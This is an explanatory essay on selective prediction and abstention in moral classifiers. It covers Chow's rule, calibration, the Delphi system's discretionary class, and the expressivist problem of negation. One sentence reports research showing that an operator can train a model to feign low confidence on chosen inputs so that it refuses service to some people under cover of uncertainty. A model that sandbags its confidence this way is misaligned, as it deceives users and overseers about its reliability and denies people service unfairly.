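# Selective prediction and calibrated abstention in machine moral classifiers

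## How a classifier can decline to answer

A moral classifier is a computer model that takes a description of an action and returns a verdict on whether the action is acceptable. The description is usually a few words of ordinary language, such as "telling a friend a comforting lie", and the verdict comes from a short fixed list, such as "wrong" and "acceptable". Developers train the model on descriptions that people have labelled, then test it on new descriptions and count how often its verdicts match the labels people gave, called reference labels.

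A model that must always return a verdict will do so even for descriptions that are hard to judge. In selective prediction, the model answers only some inputs, chosen so that its answers are more reliable. It abstains on the rest, outputting none of the available verdicts. Engineers also call this the reject option.

In most applications, an abstention needs no interpretation. When a program that reads chest X-rays abstains, for example, a radiologist looks at the image instead. Abstentions on moral questions are harder to interpret because people abstain on them too, and for different reasons. Someone who won't say whether a comforting lie was wrong may have thought it over and reached no view, or may have a definite view and prefer to keep it private. A classifier that abstains also gives no answer, and it is not obvious which of these two people it resembles, if either. The first step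 is to look at how the classifier comes to abstain.

A typical classifier computes a score for each verdict and rescales the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, which developers read as probabilities. Suppose the comforting lie gets 0.7 for "wrong" and 0.3 for "acceptable". The model's confidence is the probability of the leading verdict, here 0.7. It estimates the chance that the reference label is "wrong", not how wrong the lie is. A lie that everybody considers slightly wrong should get a number close to 1, and one that half of people condemn and half approve should get close to 0.5.

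### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, who worked on machines for recognising printed characters, published the basic rule for abstaining in 1970. It needs only a price for each outcome. Let a correct verdict cost nothing, an error cost 1 and an abstention cost c. A verdict with probability p is mistaken with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 1 − p, and the cheapest verdict to give is the one with the highest probability. Call that probability p_max. Abstaining costs c whatever the input is. It is therefore the cheaper choice when

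c < 1 − p_max, or equivalently p_max < 1 − c.

At exact equality the two choices cost the same, and authors differ on which to prefer.

If c = 0.2, an abstention is a fifth as bad as an error, and the classifier needs a confidence of 0.8 before it answers. It gives the comforting lie a 0.7 probability of being "wrong", so answering "wrong" has an expected loss of 0.3. Abstaining has a lower loss, 0.2, so the classifier abstains. Suppose a different lie, told to spare a dying man some bad news, has a 0.3 probability of being "wrong". The leading verdict is now "acceptable", with probability 0.7, and answering again has an expected loss of 0.3. The classifier therefore abstains on both lies, although its leading verdicts on them are opposite.

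With two verdicts, the classifier abstains when the probability of one chosen verdict falls within a middle band. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) give the band for c = 0.2 as 0.2 to 0.8. They also point out that the exact probability doesn't matter on either side of this band. For example, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 produce the same output.

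With two verdicts, the abstention penalty c has to stay below 0.5. The more likely verdict always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the expected penalty for answering is never more than 0.5, and a classifier with a higher penalty for abstaining would always answer. A third verdict raises the limit. If the verdicts were "wrong", "acceptable" and "praiseworthy", the leading probability could fall as low as one third, and a classifier with c set to 0.6 would still abstain on some inputs. Charoenphakdee and colleagues keep c below 0.5 even with many classes, which ensures that the classifier abstains whenever its leading verdict is more likely mistaken than right.

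The two kinds of error can carry different penalties. Suppose the penalty is 2 for excusing an action labelled "wrong" but still 1 for condemning an acceptable one. If the penalty for abstaining is c = 0.2, the classifier should answer "acceptable" only when the probability of "wrong" is below 0.1, and abstain when it is between 0.1 and 0.8. Whether the classifier abstains therefore depends on the penalties as well as the evidence, and someone who sees only an abstention cannot tell which of them produced it.

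### Coverage and selective risk

It is hard to decide how heavily to penalize abstentions relative to errors. In a moral classifier, for example, someone would have to say how many wrongly condemned lies are as bad as one abstention. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difficulty with an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. They prefer to describe a classifier by two measurable quantities instead of setting penalties.

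Coverage is the share of inputs that receive a verdict, and selective risk is the error rate among those inputs. Let g(x) be 1 when the classifier answers input x and 0 when it abstains, and let error(x) be 1 for a mistaken verdict and 0 for a correct one. Coverage is then the average of g(x), and selective risk is the average of error(x) × g(x), divided by coverage. In threshold abstention, the most common method, the system computes a verdict first and suppresses it if the confidence falls below a cut-off. Chow's rule sets this cut-off at 1 − c, where c is the penalty for abstaining and a mistaken verdict has a penalty of 1.

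Here are ten invented judgments, in order of confidence.

| Action | Probability of "wrong" | Leading verdict | Confidence | Reference label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking money from a colleague's wallet | 0.98 | wrong | 0.98 | wrong |
| Carrying a neighbour's shopping | 0.03 | acceptable | 0.97 | acceptable |
| Turning down a party invitation | 0.08 | acceptable | 0.92 | acceptable |
| Reading a partner's diary in secret | 0.91 | wrong | 0.91 | wrong |
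| Keeping extra change given by mistake | 0.86 | wrong | 0.86 | wrong |
| Reporting a friend's tax fraud | 0.17 | acceptable | 0.83 | wrong |
| Telling a friend a comforting lie | 0.70 | wrong | 0.70 | acceptable |
| Missing a cousin's wedding for a work trip | 0.35 | acceptable | 0.65 | acceptable |
| Ignoring a message from a former partner | 0.58 | wrong | 0.58 | acceptable |
| Telling a child that a dead pet ran away | 0.45 | acceptable | 0.55 | acceptable |

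Three of the ten leading verdicts disagree with the label: those on the tax fraud, the comforting lie and the ignored message.

| Threshold | Verdicts given | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |
| 0.6 | 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 60% | 1 | 17% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. Raising the threshold can never increase coverage, but it can increase risk. A threshold just above 0.55 removes only the verdict on the dead pet, which was correct, and leaves three errors among nine answers, or 33%. With a large sample and a decent confidence score, most of these increases disappear. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) reports coverage and accuracy for a general-purpose model, not a moral classifier, that picks among listed options. With no threshold, the model was right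 81.5% of the time. At a threshold of 0.8 it kept 67.9% of its answers, and 95.0% of those were right. At 0.9 it kept 56.0%, and 97.4% of those were right.

### Calibration and ranking

Chow's rule takes the probabilities at face value, and a model's probabilities may deserve no such trust. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the frequency with which it is right: of all the verdicts it gives at 80% confidence, 80% agree with the reference label. The usual measure of failure is expected calibration error. To compute it, sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of verdicts in it:

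ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|,

where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. For the table of ten, two bins will do. The six verdicts above 0.8 have an average confidence of 0.91 and an accuracy of 0.83. The four below have an average confidence of 0.62 and an accuracy of 0.50. The weighted average of the two gaps comes to about 0.095, so this invented classifier is overconfident by nine or ten percentage points (ten cases are far too few to establish that about a real one).

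If a classifier is calibrated and answers only when its confidence is at least 1 − c, its selective risk cannot exceed c. Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024) prove this standard result in *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards*. The idea of the proof is to group the answered inputs by confidence. With a threshold of 0.8, calibration means that 80% of the verdicts are correct in the group at 0.80, 90% in the group at 0.90, and so on. Every group is at least 80% correct, so the error rate across all answered inputs is at most 20%.

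This guarantee has two limits that matter for moral verdicts. First, it concerns an average, so an overall accuracy of 80% is compatible with 95% on theft and 60% on duties to relatives. Calibration can also vary across subjects. The model that Allahyar and colleagues tested had a calibration error of 2.0% overall, but 1.8% on language tasks and 7.5% on questions of knowledge, so a good overall figure is weak evidence of good calibration on moral questions. Second, a perfectly calibrated model may be unable to tell right actions from wrong ones. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, give the example of a predictor that always outputs the average. If 60% of the actions in a collection are labelled "wrong", a model that returns 0.6 for every action is perfectly calibrated, but at c = 0.2 it abstains on all of them.

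A developer can choose a good threshold even if the confidences are not calibrated, provided that they put the inputs in a sensible order. If every confidence in the table is squared and the threshold is moved from 0.8 to 0.64, the classifier still gives the same six verdicts, although the new numbers are no use as probabilities. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method relies on this. It needs labelled inputs that were not used in training. The procedure sorts them by confidence, tries a threshold near the middle and counts the errors above it. From that count it computes an upper limit on the true error rate, which is the rate at which so few errors would occur by chance with only a small probability δ. If the limit is below the target, the procedure tries a lower threshold to increase coverage; otherwise it tries a higher one. It divides δ by the number of tries to account for the repeated testing.

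The upper limit on the error rate depends heavily on the size of the labelled set. Above a threshold of 0.9, the table has four verdicts, all correct. With δ = 0.05 and a threshold fixed in advance, the upper limit b solves (1 − b)^4 = 0.05, which gives b = 0.53. Four correct verdicts therefore rule out only error rates above 53%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 verdicts, all correct.

The method works well with thousands of examples. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes with 93.5% accuracy. They set a maximum error rate of 1%, with δ = 0.001, and used about 5,000 labelled photographs to choose the threshold. The network then answered on 78.6% of a similar number of new photographs and was wrong on 0.92% of those it answered.

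A bad ordering is harder to repair. Rabanser (2025) shows in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that the common fix of adjusting the confidences after training does not help here, because an adjustment that always turns a higher number into a higher number leaves their order unchanged. In the table, the mistaken verdict on the tax fraud has a confidence of 0.83 and the correct verdict on the wedding has 0.65, so the mistaken verdict will still rank higher after any such adjustment. A perfect ordering would place all seven correct verdicts first and reach 70% coverage without an error. In the actual ordering the sixth verdict is wrong, so coverage without an error stops at 50%.

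### Ambiguity and unfamiliarity

Low confidence has more than one cause. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), separates ambiguity from novelty. An input is ambiguous when several verdicts look likely, and novel when it is unlike the training data. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes novel inputs as lying in a region with little or no training data.

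The comforting lie is a case of ambiguity. Any large collection of everyday moral judgments will include many white lies, some labeled acceptable and others wrong, because annotators disagree or because the answer depends on what the lie was about. A probability of 0.7 may then be exactly right, and another thousand examples would not change it. For "switching off a digital copy of a friend who has died", the problem may instead be a lack of data. If nothing in the training data resembles this case, there are no conflicting labels, and more examples would help a great deal.

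A threshold on the leading probability works much better for ambiguous cases than for unfamiliar ones. The model's probabilities for an unfamiliar input depend on the surface features it shares with familiar inputs, and they can be high. The digital copy might get 0.95 for "acceptable" because the training data contained many harmless descriptions of switching off appliances. Rabanser notes that the leading probability tends to be too high on unrecognisable inputs, and that when the data in use differ from the training data, a selective system may abstain too often or answer when it should abstain. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee also no longer holds in that situation, because it assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the labelled ones. An abstention produced by a threshold is therefore some evidence that the case is ambiguous, but a confident verdict is poor evidence that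 the case is familiar.

### From Chow to language models

Chow's analysis assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, which nobody has in real problems. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) makes this point and cites Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performs badly when the probability estimates are far off. Much of the later research is on methods that don't need this assumption.

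*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) introduced the term "selective classification" and a theory of the trade-off between risk and coverage. It studies the ideal case in which at least one rule available to the learner labels everything correctly. Its strategy keeps every rule that fits the training data and answers only where all of those rules agree. Since the correct rule is among them, the answers are never wrong. For some common families of rules, however, the training data can force the strategy to abstain everywhere. The strategy uses no confidence threshold, and El-Yaniv and Wiener remark that the best selection function in their setting does not come from thresholding a score.

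Geifman and El-Yaniv applied selective prediction to deep neural networks in 2017, and recent research examines why such systems still fall short of a perfect ordering of their predictions. Rabanser divides the shortfall into five parts, including ranking errors and label noise. Label noise is a serious problem for any moral classifier because better engineering cannot remove it.

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, apply the idea to language models that reason in writing before they answer. They attach a small network that estimates, word by word, the chance that the finished answer will be correct. The model stops as soon as the estimate falls below the value placed on abstaining, so it repeats Chow's comparison throughout the answer. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, one model was right 43% of the time when it answered everything. When it abstained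 on 90% of the problems, it was right on 91% of the rest, compared with 75% for the best rival method. Allahyar and colleagues distinguish the threshold, which the user imposes from outside, from learned abstention, in which training teaches the model to choose among options that include "I don't know".

### Two readings of an abstention

The classifier abstained on the comforting lie because its probability of 0.7 fell below the threshold of 0.8. On one reading, the abstention conceals a hidden verdict, which the system has computed, or would reliably give if forced, but does not report. The program found the leading verdict, "wrong", before it compared the confidence with the threshold, and without that comparison it would have displayed "wrong". It would likewise have displayed "acceptable" for the dying man's lie, so the blank covered two opposite answers. Sometimes the concealment is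 deliberate. Rabanser shows that a dishonest operator can train a model to report low confidence on chosen kinds of input while it stays accurate elsewhere, and so use uncertainty as a pretext for refusing service to some people.

On the other reading, abstention is withheld judgment, the state of having considered a question without settling on a verdict. A defender of this reading will say that a model that assigns 0.7 to "wrong" has not yet reached a verdict on the lie, just as someone who puts the chance of rain at 70% has not asserted that it will rain. In Chow's derivation, "wrong", "acceptable" and abstention are three options, and the rule selects the one with the lowest expected loss. On this view, it is only an implementation detail that the code computes the leading verdict first.

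A system can produce the same abstentions without computing a leading verdict. Charoenphakdee and colleagues show how to build such a system for two classes. One classifier decides whether the probability of "wrong" is above 0.2, and another decides whether it is above 0.8. Two yeses give "wrong", two noes give "acceptable", and a yes followed by a no gives an abstention. If both classifiers are accurate, the system abstains on the comforting lie at 0.7 and the dying man's lie at 0.3 without determining which side of 0.5 either falls on. When Davidov and colleagues stop a model's reasoning early, the model may also stop before it has written any answer.

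These systems may still lean toward an answer. The raw scores inside the two classifiers could differ between the two lies, and a language model made to finish its reasoning would produce some answer. But a leaning counts as a hidden verdict only if the system gives that verdict reliably when forced. Under El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy, a forced answer can fail this test because, where the rules that fit the data disagree, the verdict would depend on which rule the programmer happened to pick.

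## Delphi and what its neutral class means

Delphi is a moral classifier that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington put online in October 2021. A visitor could type "ignoring a phone call from my friend" and read the verdict "it's rude". The site received more than four million queries. Delphi sorts actions into three classes: negative, discretionary and positive. The discretionary class is a verdict like the other two, though it can be mistaken for declining to answer.

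### From crowdworkers' judgments to verdicts

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe training Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which pairs descriptions of everyday situations with judgments that crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) had made for earlier datasets. It holds 1.7 million examples, though far fewer separate judgments. The largest source, Social Chemistry, contains 292,000 rules of thumb, such as that it's rude to run the blender at 5am. Jiang and colleagues turned these into about 970,000 examples by presenting actions alone, as questions, and together with the situations that had prompted the rules. They also paired rules with reversed versions to make 478,000 statements for Delphi to accept or reject.

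Delphi is built on T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters that takes text as input and generates text as output. The team started with a version that had extra training on common-sense questions and trained it on the Norm Bank for about three days. Delphi has two main modes. In free-form mode, it takes an action and outputs a class, coded −1, 0 or 1, followed by a short verdict in words. "Killing a bear" gets "it's wrong", "killing a bear to save a child" gets "it's okay", and "killing a bear to please a child" gets "it's wrong". In yes/no mode, it takes a moral statement, such as "women cannot be scientists", and outputs agreement or disagreement.

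Of Delphi's four sources of free-form examples, only Social Chemistry distinguishes all three classes. The other three have two labels each, in effect good and bad, and one of them, ETHICS, deliberately left out divisive cases. Delphi therefore learned its neutral class from a single dataset, and none of the labels the team took from the four sources means "cannot tell".

### Whether Delphi ever abstained

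Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Delphi abstained. Jiang and colleagues describe no confidence threshold and no fourth output. The worded verdicts also left little room for abstention, since the team sorted about 1,000 of these phrases into positive and negative, and the sorted phrases covered about 98% of the text labels in the Norm Bank. As future work, they ask whether machines could learn to give confidence scores across contradictory judgments.

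Outside researchers found the same three classes of output on the public site. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) tested version 1.0.4 with psychological questionnaires and moral dilemmas, and they report no other kind. Delphi approved of diverting a runaway streetcar so that it kills one worker instead of five, but disapproved of pushing a man off a bridge to stop it. An early version had put "aborting a baby" in the negative class with the words "it's murder", while version 1.0.4 put it in the positive class with "it's acceptable". This was a strong case for abstaining, because Americans disagree about abortion. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2021 poll in which 59% wanted it to be legal in all or most cases and 39% wanted it illegal, although the poll asked about law, which is a slightly different question from the one Delphi answered.

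Jiang and colleagues could have applied a threshold to Delphi's class scores to decide when to withhold a verdict, but they never used the scores that way. They used them to rank stories in an experiment on story writing. Another model proposed five possible next sentences at a time, and Delphi gave each resulting story a score for each of the three classes. The researchers subtracted the negative score from the positive one and generally kept the story with the highest result.

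### Discretionary as permission

Jiang and colleagues define "discretionary" as a neutral class for actions that are up to the individual. Assigning an action to this class answers the moral question, which "I don't know" would not do. For example, if someone asks whether it is wrong to skip a party, "that's up to you" tells them that they may skip it.

The team's handling of the neutral class, discretionary, fits the reading that it means an act is permitted, not that the model abstains. They note that the line between positive and discretionary is often blurry. Eating apples is good, but Delphi calls it discretionary because it has no strong moral implications, and it is obviously not bad. They therefore merge discretionary with positive for a second measure of accuracy. Merging would make no sense if the neutral class meant abstention, because a classifier that abstains on an act has not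 approved of it. A later paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), supports the same reading. It gives an example of a rule under which a killing that protects life probably counts as neutral because the purpose may justify it, and a justified killing is permitted.

Fraser and colleagues treat the neutral class differently in scoring their questionnaires, giving one point when Delphi's output agrees that an action is right, half a point when it is neutral, and none when it disagrees. A neutral output therefore counts as half an approval in their scoring and as a full approval in the merged accuracy. Half a point may be a sensible compromise for a questionnaire, but it places "up to you" midway between right and wrong, where one might expect "undecided" to be.

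The definition also shows only what the developers meant by the class, and Delphi did not apply it consistently. Fraser and colleagues gave Delphi 16 descriptions of odd but harmless behaviour, such as putting ketchup all over a Caesar salad. These are clearly matters of individual choice, but Delphi classified 11 of them as wrong and none as discretionary. It did classify *not* torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb as discretionary, with the words "it's expected", even though a choice that people expect of someone is not really left up to them. A neutral output from Delphi therefore means that the action is permitted, but it is weak evidence that the people who labelled the data would have said so.

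### What merging does to accuracy and abstention

Jiang and colleagues report Delphi's accuracy with three classes and with two, merging discretionary and positive. On the validation set, which they kept out of training and used during development, Delphi chose the right class 80.4% of the time with three classes and 93.5% with two. On the separate test set, the figures were 79.6% and 92.7%. The paper's headline figure of 92.8% is for Delphi's worded verdicts rather than its classes. It matches the average of the rates at which human evaluators found those verdicts plausible, 91.2% in free-form mode and 94.3% in yes/no mode.

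Delphi errs on 19.6% of the validation examples with three classes and on 6.5% when "good" and "up to you" are merged. Confusions between those two classes account for the other 13.1 points, or two thirds of its three-way errors. Merging also makes the task easier for any model, since always guessing the most common class is right 40.6% of the time with three classes and 66.1% with two.

Suppose a developer will accept an error rate of 10%. With two classes, Delphi meets that target on this validation set while answering every question. With three classes, the same model has to abstain on some questions to meet the target.

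Single cases show the difference more sharply. The probabilities below are invented.

| Action | Negative | Discretionary | Positive | Three classes, threshold 0.8 | Merged, threshold 0.8 | Merged, no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a teenager's messages | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | abstain | abstain | acceptable (0.55) |
| Eating an apple | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 | abstain | acceptable | acceptable (0.98) |
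| Painting a front door green | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | discretionary | acceptable | acceptable (0.98) |

For the teenager's messages, the model gives "wrong" and "good" a probability of 0.45 each. Merging adds the discretionary 0.10 to the positive side, so without a threshold the output becomes "acceptable" at 0.55. A parent who saw only the word "acceptable" would not know that the model gave "wrong" a 45% chance. Merging can even reverse a verdict. If the negative class has a probability of 0.40 and the other two have 0.30 each, the negative class is the most likely of the three, but the merged classifier returns "acceptable" at 0.60.

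The apple example has the opposite problem. The model assigns almost no probability to eating it being wrong, and splits the rest between good and merely allowed. A three-way threshold of 0.8 still makes the model abstain, and a user who saw the blank might well suspect that the model had detected something wrong with eating apples. A better output would be "acceptable", perhaps with a note that the model cannot determine whether it is also good.

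A reject rule therefore depends on which question the classes are used to answer. A filter that blocks wrongful actions needs only the probability of "negative", so it has no reason to abstain on the apple. A program that picks out praiseworthy actions needs all three classes and should abstain on it. The choice of classes also affects whether an abstention conceals a verdict. For the teenager's messages, the three-way classifier gives two opposite verdicts the same top probability, while the merged classifier would reliably return "acceptable" if forced to answer.

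The score from the story experiment, positive minus negative, loses this information. It is zero both for the teenager's messages, where probability is split evenly between condemnation and praise, and for the green door, where nearly all of it is on the judgment that the matter is up to the individual. This may not matter when choosing among stories, but a threshold on the score would treat both cases alike.

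Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, observe that a model trained in this way can at best reproduce the spread of answers that a poll of the people behind the data would have given. On that reading, probabilities of 0.45 against 0.45 describe a divided public. They can reflect that division better if the training data preserve it. For an improved model called Delphi+, Jiang and colleagues took 78,131 queries that visitors had sent to the site, many of them about gender, race or religion, and had at least three annotators check Delphi's answer to each. They kept conflicting answers to the same query in the training data. Accuracy figures do not show whether the resulting probabilities match the real shares of opinion, which is a matter of calibration.

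### Delphi-Hybrid and its constraint graph

Delphi makes some errors that people rarely make. For example, it called "performing genocide" wrong but "performing genocide if it creates jobs" okay. In their 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues try to catch such errors with Delphi-Hybrid, a system that compares Delphi's verdict on an action with its verdicts on related descriptions and with explicit moral rules.

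The system first rewords the description in several ways and splits it into parts, such as "shooting a bear" and "save your child". Delphi judges the original, the rewordings and the parts. A separate program applies rules based on ten principles from the moral philosopher Bernard Gert, among them "do not kill". Each of these judgments becomes a node, with the value −1, 0 or 1, in what is called a moral constraint graph. An edge joins two nodes whose judgments conflict logically, for instance when a description and its rewording are judged differently.

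To get from the graph to one verdict, the system decides which nodes to keep. It treats this as a maximum satisfiability problem (MAX-SAT), in which a solver looks for the choice that satisfies as many constraints as possible. Let x_i be 1 if the system keeps node i and 0 if it drops it, and let w_i be the node's weight. The solver maximizes

Σ w_i x_i + Σ x_ij, where x_ij is 0 or 1 and x_ij ≤ 2 − x_i − x_j.

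The second sum runs over the conflicting pairs. The inequality forces x_ij to 0 when the system keeps both nodes of a pair and otherwise lets it be 1, so each resolved conflict adds 1 to the sum. Delphi's judgments of the original description and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, and all other nodes have a weight of 1. The team chose these weights because they worked well on development data. The system then takes a majority vote of the remaining nodes to reach its verdict.

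In the comforting lie example, using invented values, Delphi judges the original and one paraphrase discretionary, while three nodes based on a rule against deceiving are negative. Each of the two discretionary nodes conflicts with each of the three negative ones, which makes six conflicts.

- Keeping all five nodes earns 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9 points and resolves no conflicts.
- Keeping only the three negative nodes earns 3 points, plus 6 for the conflicts, which is also 9.
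- Keeping only the two discretionary nodes earns 6 + 6 = 12, the highest possible total.

The verdict is therefore "discretionary". If every node had a weight of 1, the two discretionary nodes would score 2 + 6 = 8 and the three negative ones 3 + 6 = 9, so the verdict would be "negative".

One of the team's examples is "mass genocide for greater good". Delphi alone returns neutral, while most of the other nodes are negative, and Delphi-Hybrid's final verdict is negative. Because the neutral class means that an action is permissible, Delphi's output was a gross error. If the class had meant that Delphi made no judgment, the output would have been oddly cautious instead. Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on a set of difficult queries from the public site, but 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. Five annotators judged each difficult query, and the team reported separately on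 the queries where they disagreed. Even on those, the majority's answer counted as correct, so a system that abstained because people were divided would have received no credit.

The paper also mentions that the system can output the graph itself when nobody needs a single judgment. Readers could then see which considerations conflict over the comforting lie and weigh them for themselves. This is closer to withholding judgment than a threshold is, because the system need not run the step that selects a verdict. But that step is deterministic, so a given graph with fixed weights always leads to the same verdict. The graph therefore hides a verdict if the weights count as part of the system. Otherwise there is no hidden verdict, because the graph alone does not determine one, as the two results for the comforting lie show.

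### The objection to issuing moral verdicts at all

Talat and colleagues object to models of this kind altogether, calling them "unsafe at any accuracy". Their central argument is that a moral judgment is a prescription. It ranks some actions or states of the world above others, so a program that issues such judgments creates and reinforces norms, whatever its makers intend. Delphi does this for any situation a visitor types in.

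They also object to drawing moral verdicts from many people's opinions. When many people guess the weight of an ox, the average can be close to the truth because the ox has a weight that anyone can check. Moral questions have no such check, and the average opinion may simply be a common prejudice, such as the hostility towards Roma people that the majority holds in some parts of Europe. Societies revise such opinions through debate, but nobody can debate with a classifier or hold it to account. A crowdworker can answer for a judgment, but Delphi recombines many workers' judgments into new verdicts that none of them made. Finally, a few words of text leave out circumstances that might change the verdict.

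Jiang and colleagues answered in a revised version of their paper. They write that Delphi is descriptive, so its output "it's bad" should be read as a prediction that people think the action is bad. They compare it to the World Values Survey, which has collected moral opinions around the world since 1981 and publishes the prevailing ones without endorsing them. They do not make the further argument that everyone should follow those opinions. They say that Delphi should not serve as a moral authority or a source of advice, and the site carries a warning to that effect. As for conflicting opinions in the data, they point out that moral philosophers also start from contradictory intuitions and work towards consistent principles.

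The comparison with a survey is fair for the training data but fits the output less well. A survey reports that 55% of people hold one view and 45% another. Delphi returned "it's wrong", the words a person would use to condemn something, and Jiang and colleagues themselves note that people tend to read intentions into machine-generated text. If the aim is to describe opinion, the natural output is the spread of opinion. Fraser and colleagues doubt that even this would help much in guiding machines, and ask what a machine should do if 70% of annotators think an action right and 30% think it wrong.

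Abstention would partly address the objection. The system would no longer present a narrow majority view as settled, and it would leave contested questions to people, who can debate them and be held responsible for what they decide. Abstention might also help when a description leaves out relevant circumstances, at least if the omission lowers the model's confidence, though asking for the missing fact would often be more useful.

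Abstaining below a confidence threshold would not fix the ox example. A prejudice that nearly everyone in the training data shares will produce high confidence, so it would pass the threshold. Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill on beliefs that a whole age held and the next found absurd. Questions about those beliefs would have been the last ones that a selective classifier trained in the earlier age abstained on. The argument that issuing verdicts is prescriptive would also still apply to every verdict the classifier did issue.

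Abstaining can itself imply a moral judgment. Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on about 8,000 statements that a particular group has a particular human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to agree with 1.3% of them, most often when the group was poor or homeless. Delphi+, with its additional labels, reduced this to 0.68%. A threshold might have turned some of the remaining denials into abstentions, but a system that affirms the right to own property for most groups and abstains for homeless people still implies that their right is open to doubt.

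## Prohibition, permission and having no view: the negation problem in metaethics

Expressivism, one of the main theories of moral language, has had great trouble explaining the difference between permitting an action and having no view of it, although the difference is easy to state in English. The theory holds that moral sentences express attitudes such as disapproval and do not primarily describe facts. Philosophers who tried to repair it had to spell out how permitting an action differs from having no view of it as a state of mind, and their work helps to show what a classifier would have to output to distinguish the two.

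### Moral sentences as expressions of attitude

For an expressivist, a person who says "lying is wrong" is expressing disapproval of lying, somewhat like a spectator booing, rather than reporting that she disapproves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* explains that if two people arguing about lying only reported their own attitudes, both reports could be true and the speakers would not disagree. Expressivists say the disagreement is a conflict between the attitudes themselves.

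The theory appeals to philosophers who doubt that wrongness is a real property of actions. It also explains why people who sincerely call something wrong usually have some motive to avoid it. Its opponents, called cognitivists, hold that moral sentences express beliefs, which can be true or false. Moral realists are cognitivists who think that many of these beliefs are true.

Expressivists now generally hold that the meaning of any sentence is the state of mind it expresses. They therefore have to explain which state "lying is not wrong" expresses, and why that state conflicts with disapproving of lying.

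### The missing place for "not"

In *Quasi-Realism, Negation, and the Frege-Geach Problem*, Unwin (1999) showed that negation is surprisingly hard for expressivists to explain. In *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, Schroeder (2008) illustrates the difficulty with a man called Jon, who thinks murder is wrong. A comforting lie is a more natural example. "Jon thinks that telling the lie is wrong" has three places for a "not", and each gives a different meaning. The expressivist's translation, "Jon disapproves of telling the lie", has only two.

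| What is true of Jon | Expressivist translation |
|---|---|
| He thinks that telling the lie is wrong | He disapproves of telling it |
| He does not think that telling the lie is wrong | He does not disapprove of telling it |
| He thinks that telling the lie is not wrong | ? |
| He thinks that not telling the lie is wrong | He disapproves of not telling it |

The missing attitude is the one Jon has when he thinks the lie is permitted. It cannot be a lack of disapproval, because Jon may lack disapproval without having thought about the lie at all. Disapproval of not telling the lie doesn't work either, because that would mean he thinks the lie is a duty.

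Schroeder proves that permission cannot be disapproval of something else. His proof starts from the way beliefs conflict. It is inconsistent to believe both that it is raining and that it is not, because this is the same attitude, belief, toward two contents that cannot both be true. Intention works the same way, but wondering does not, because a person can consistently wonder whether it is raining and also whether it is not. Schroeder calls belief and intention inconsistency-transmitting attitudes, and expressivists hope that disapproval is another.

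Suppose "telling the lie is not wrong" expresses disapproval of some x. To conflict with disapproval of telling the lie, x must be incompatible with telling it. By the same reasoning, "not telling the lie is not wrong" expresses disapproval of some y that is incompatible with not telling it. Doing x means not telling the lie, and doing y means telling it, so x and y are incompatible. Disapproving of both would therefore be inconsistent. But anyone who considers the lie optional accepts both sentences without inconsistency.

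Most expressivists responded by adding a separate attitude, tolerance, to fill the gap. They then had to explain why nobody can consistently disapprove of the lie and tolerate it. These are two different attitudes with the same content, so the explanation that works for belief does not apply. Schroeder compares the expressivist to someone who believes in two unrelated properties, permissibility and impermissibility, and announces that nothing can have both. Even if that is true, the expressivist has assumed what needed explaining.

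The problem also extends to other complex sentences. "Lying is wrong and stealing is wrong" needs its own attitude, the negation of that sentence needs another, and so on without end. Horgan and Timmons accepted this consequence in 2006 and posited a new kind of mental state for each logical construction.

### Ruling out plans

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* describes a different approach by Allan Gibbard, who represents a moral judgment by the combinations of facts and plans it rules out. For example, judging that an action is permissible rules out believing that the action is a lie while having a plan that excludes lying. To make this precise, Gibbard imagines hyperplanners, who have a settled plan for every possible situation.

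Unwin (2001) raised the negation problem against an earlier version of this logic in *Norms and Negation*, and Schroeder finds it again in the later one. Gibbard's hyperplanners always decide either to do an action or not to do it. James Dreier proposed in 2006 to let them also be indifferent, which means having decided that the choice does not matter. They still cannot be undecided, which would mean not having made up their minds. With Dreier's addition, a hyperplanner can decide to tell the comforting lie, decide not to tell it, or be indifferent.

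| Jon's state | Planner who rejects the lie | Planner who is indifferent | Planner who insists on the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks telling it is wrong | compatible | ruled out | ruled out |
| Thinks telling it is not wrong | ruled out | compatible | compatible |
| Thinks not telling it is wrong | ruled out | ruled out | compatible |
| Has no view | compatible | compatible | compatible |

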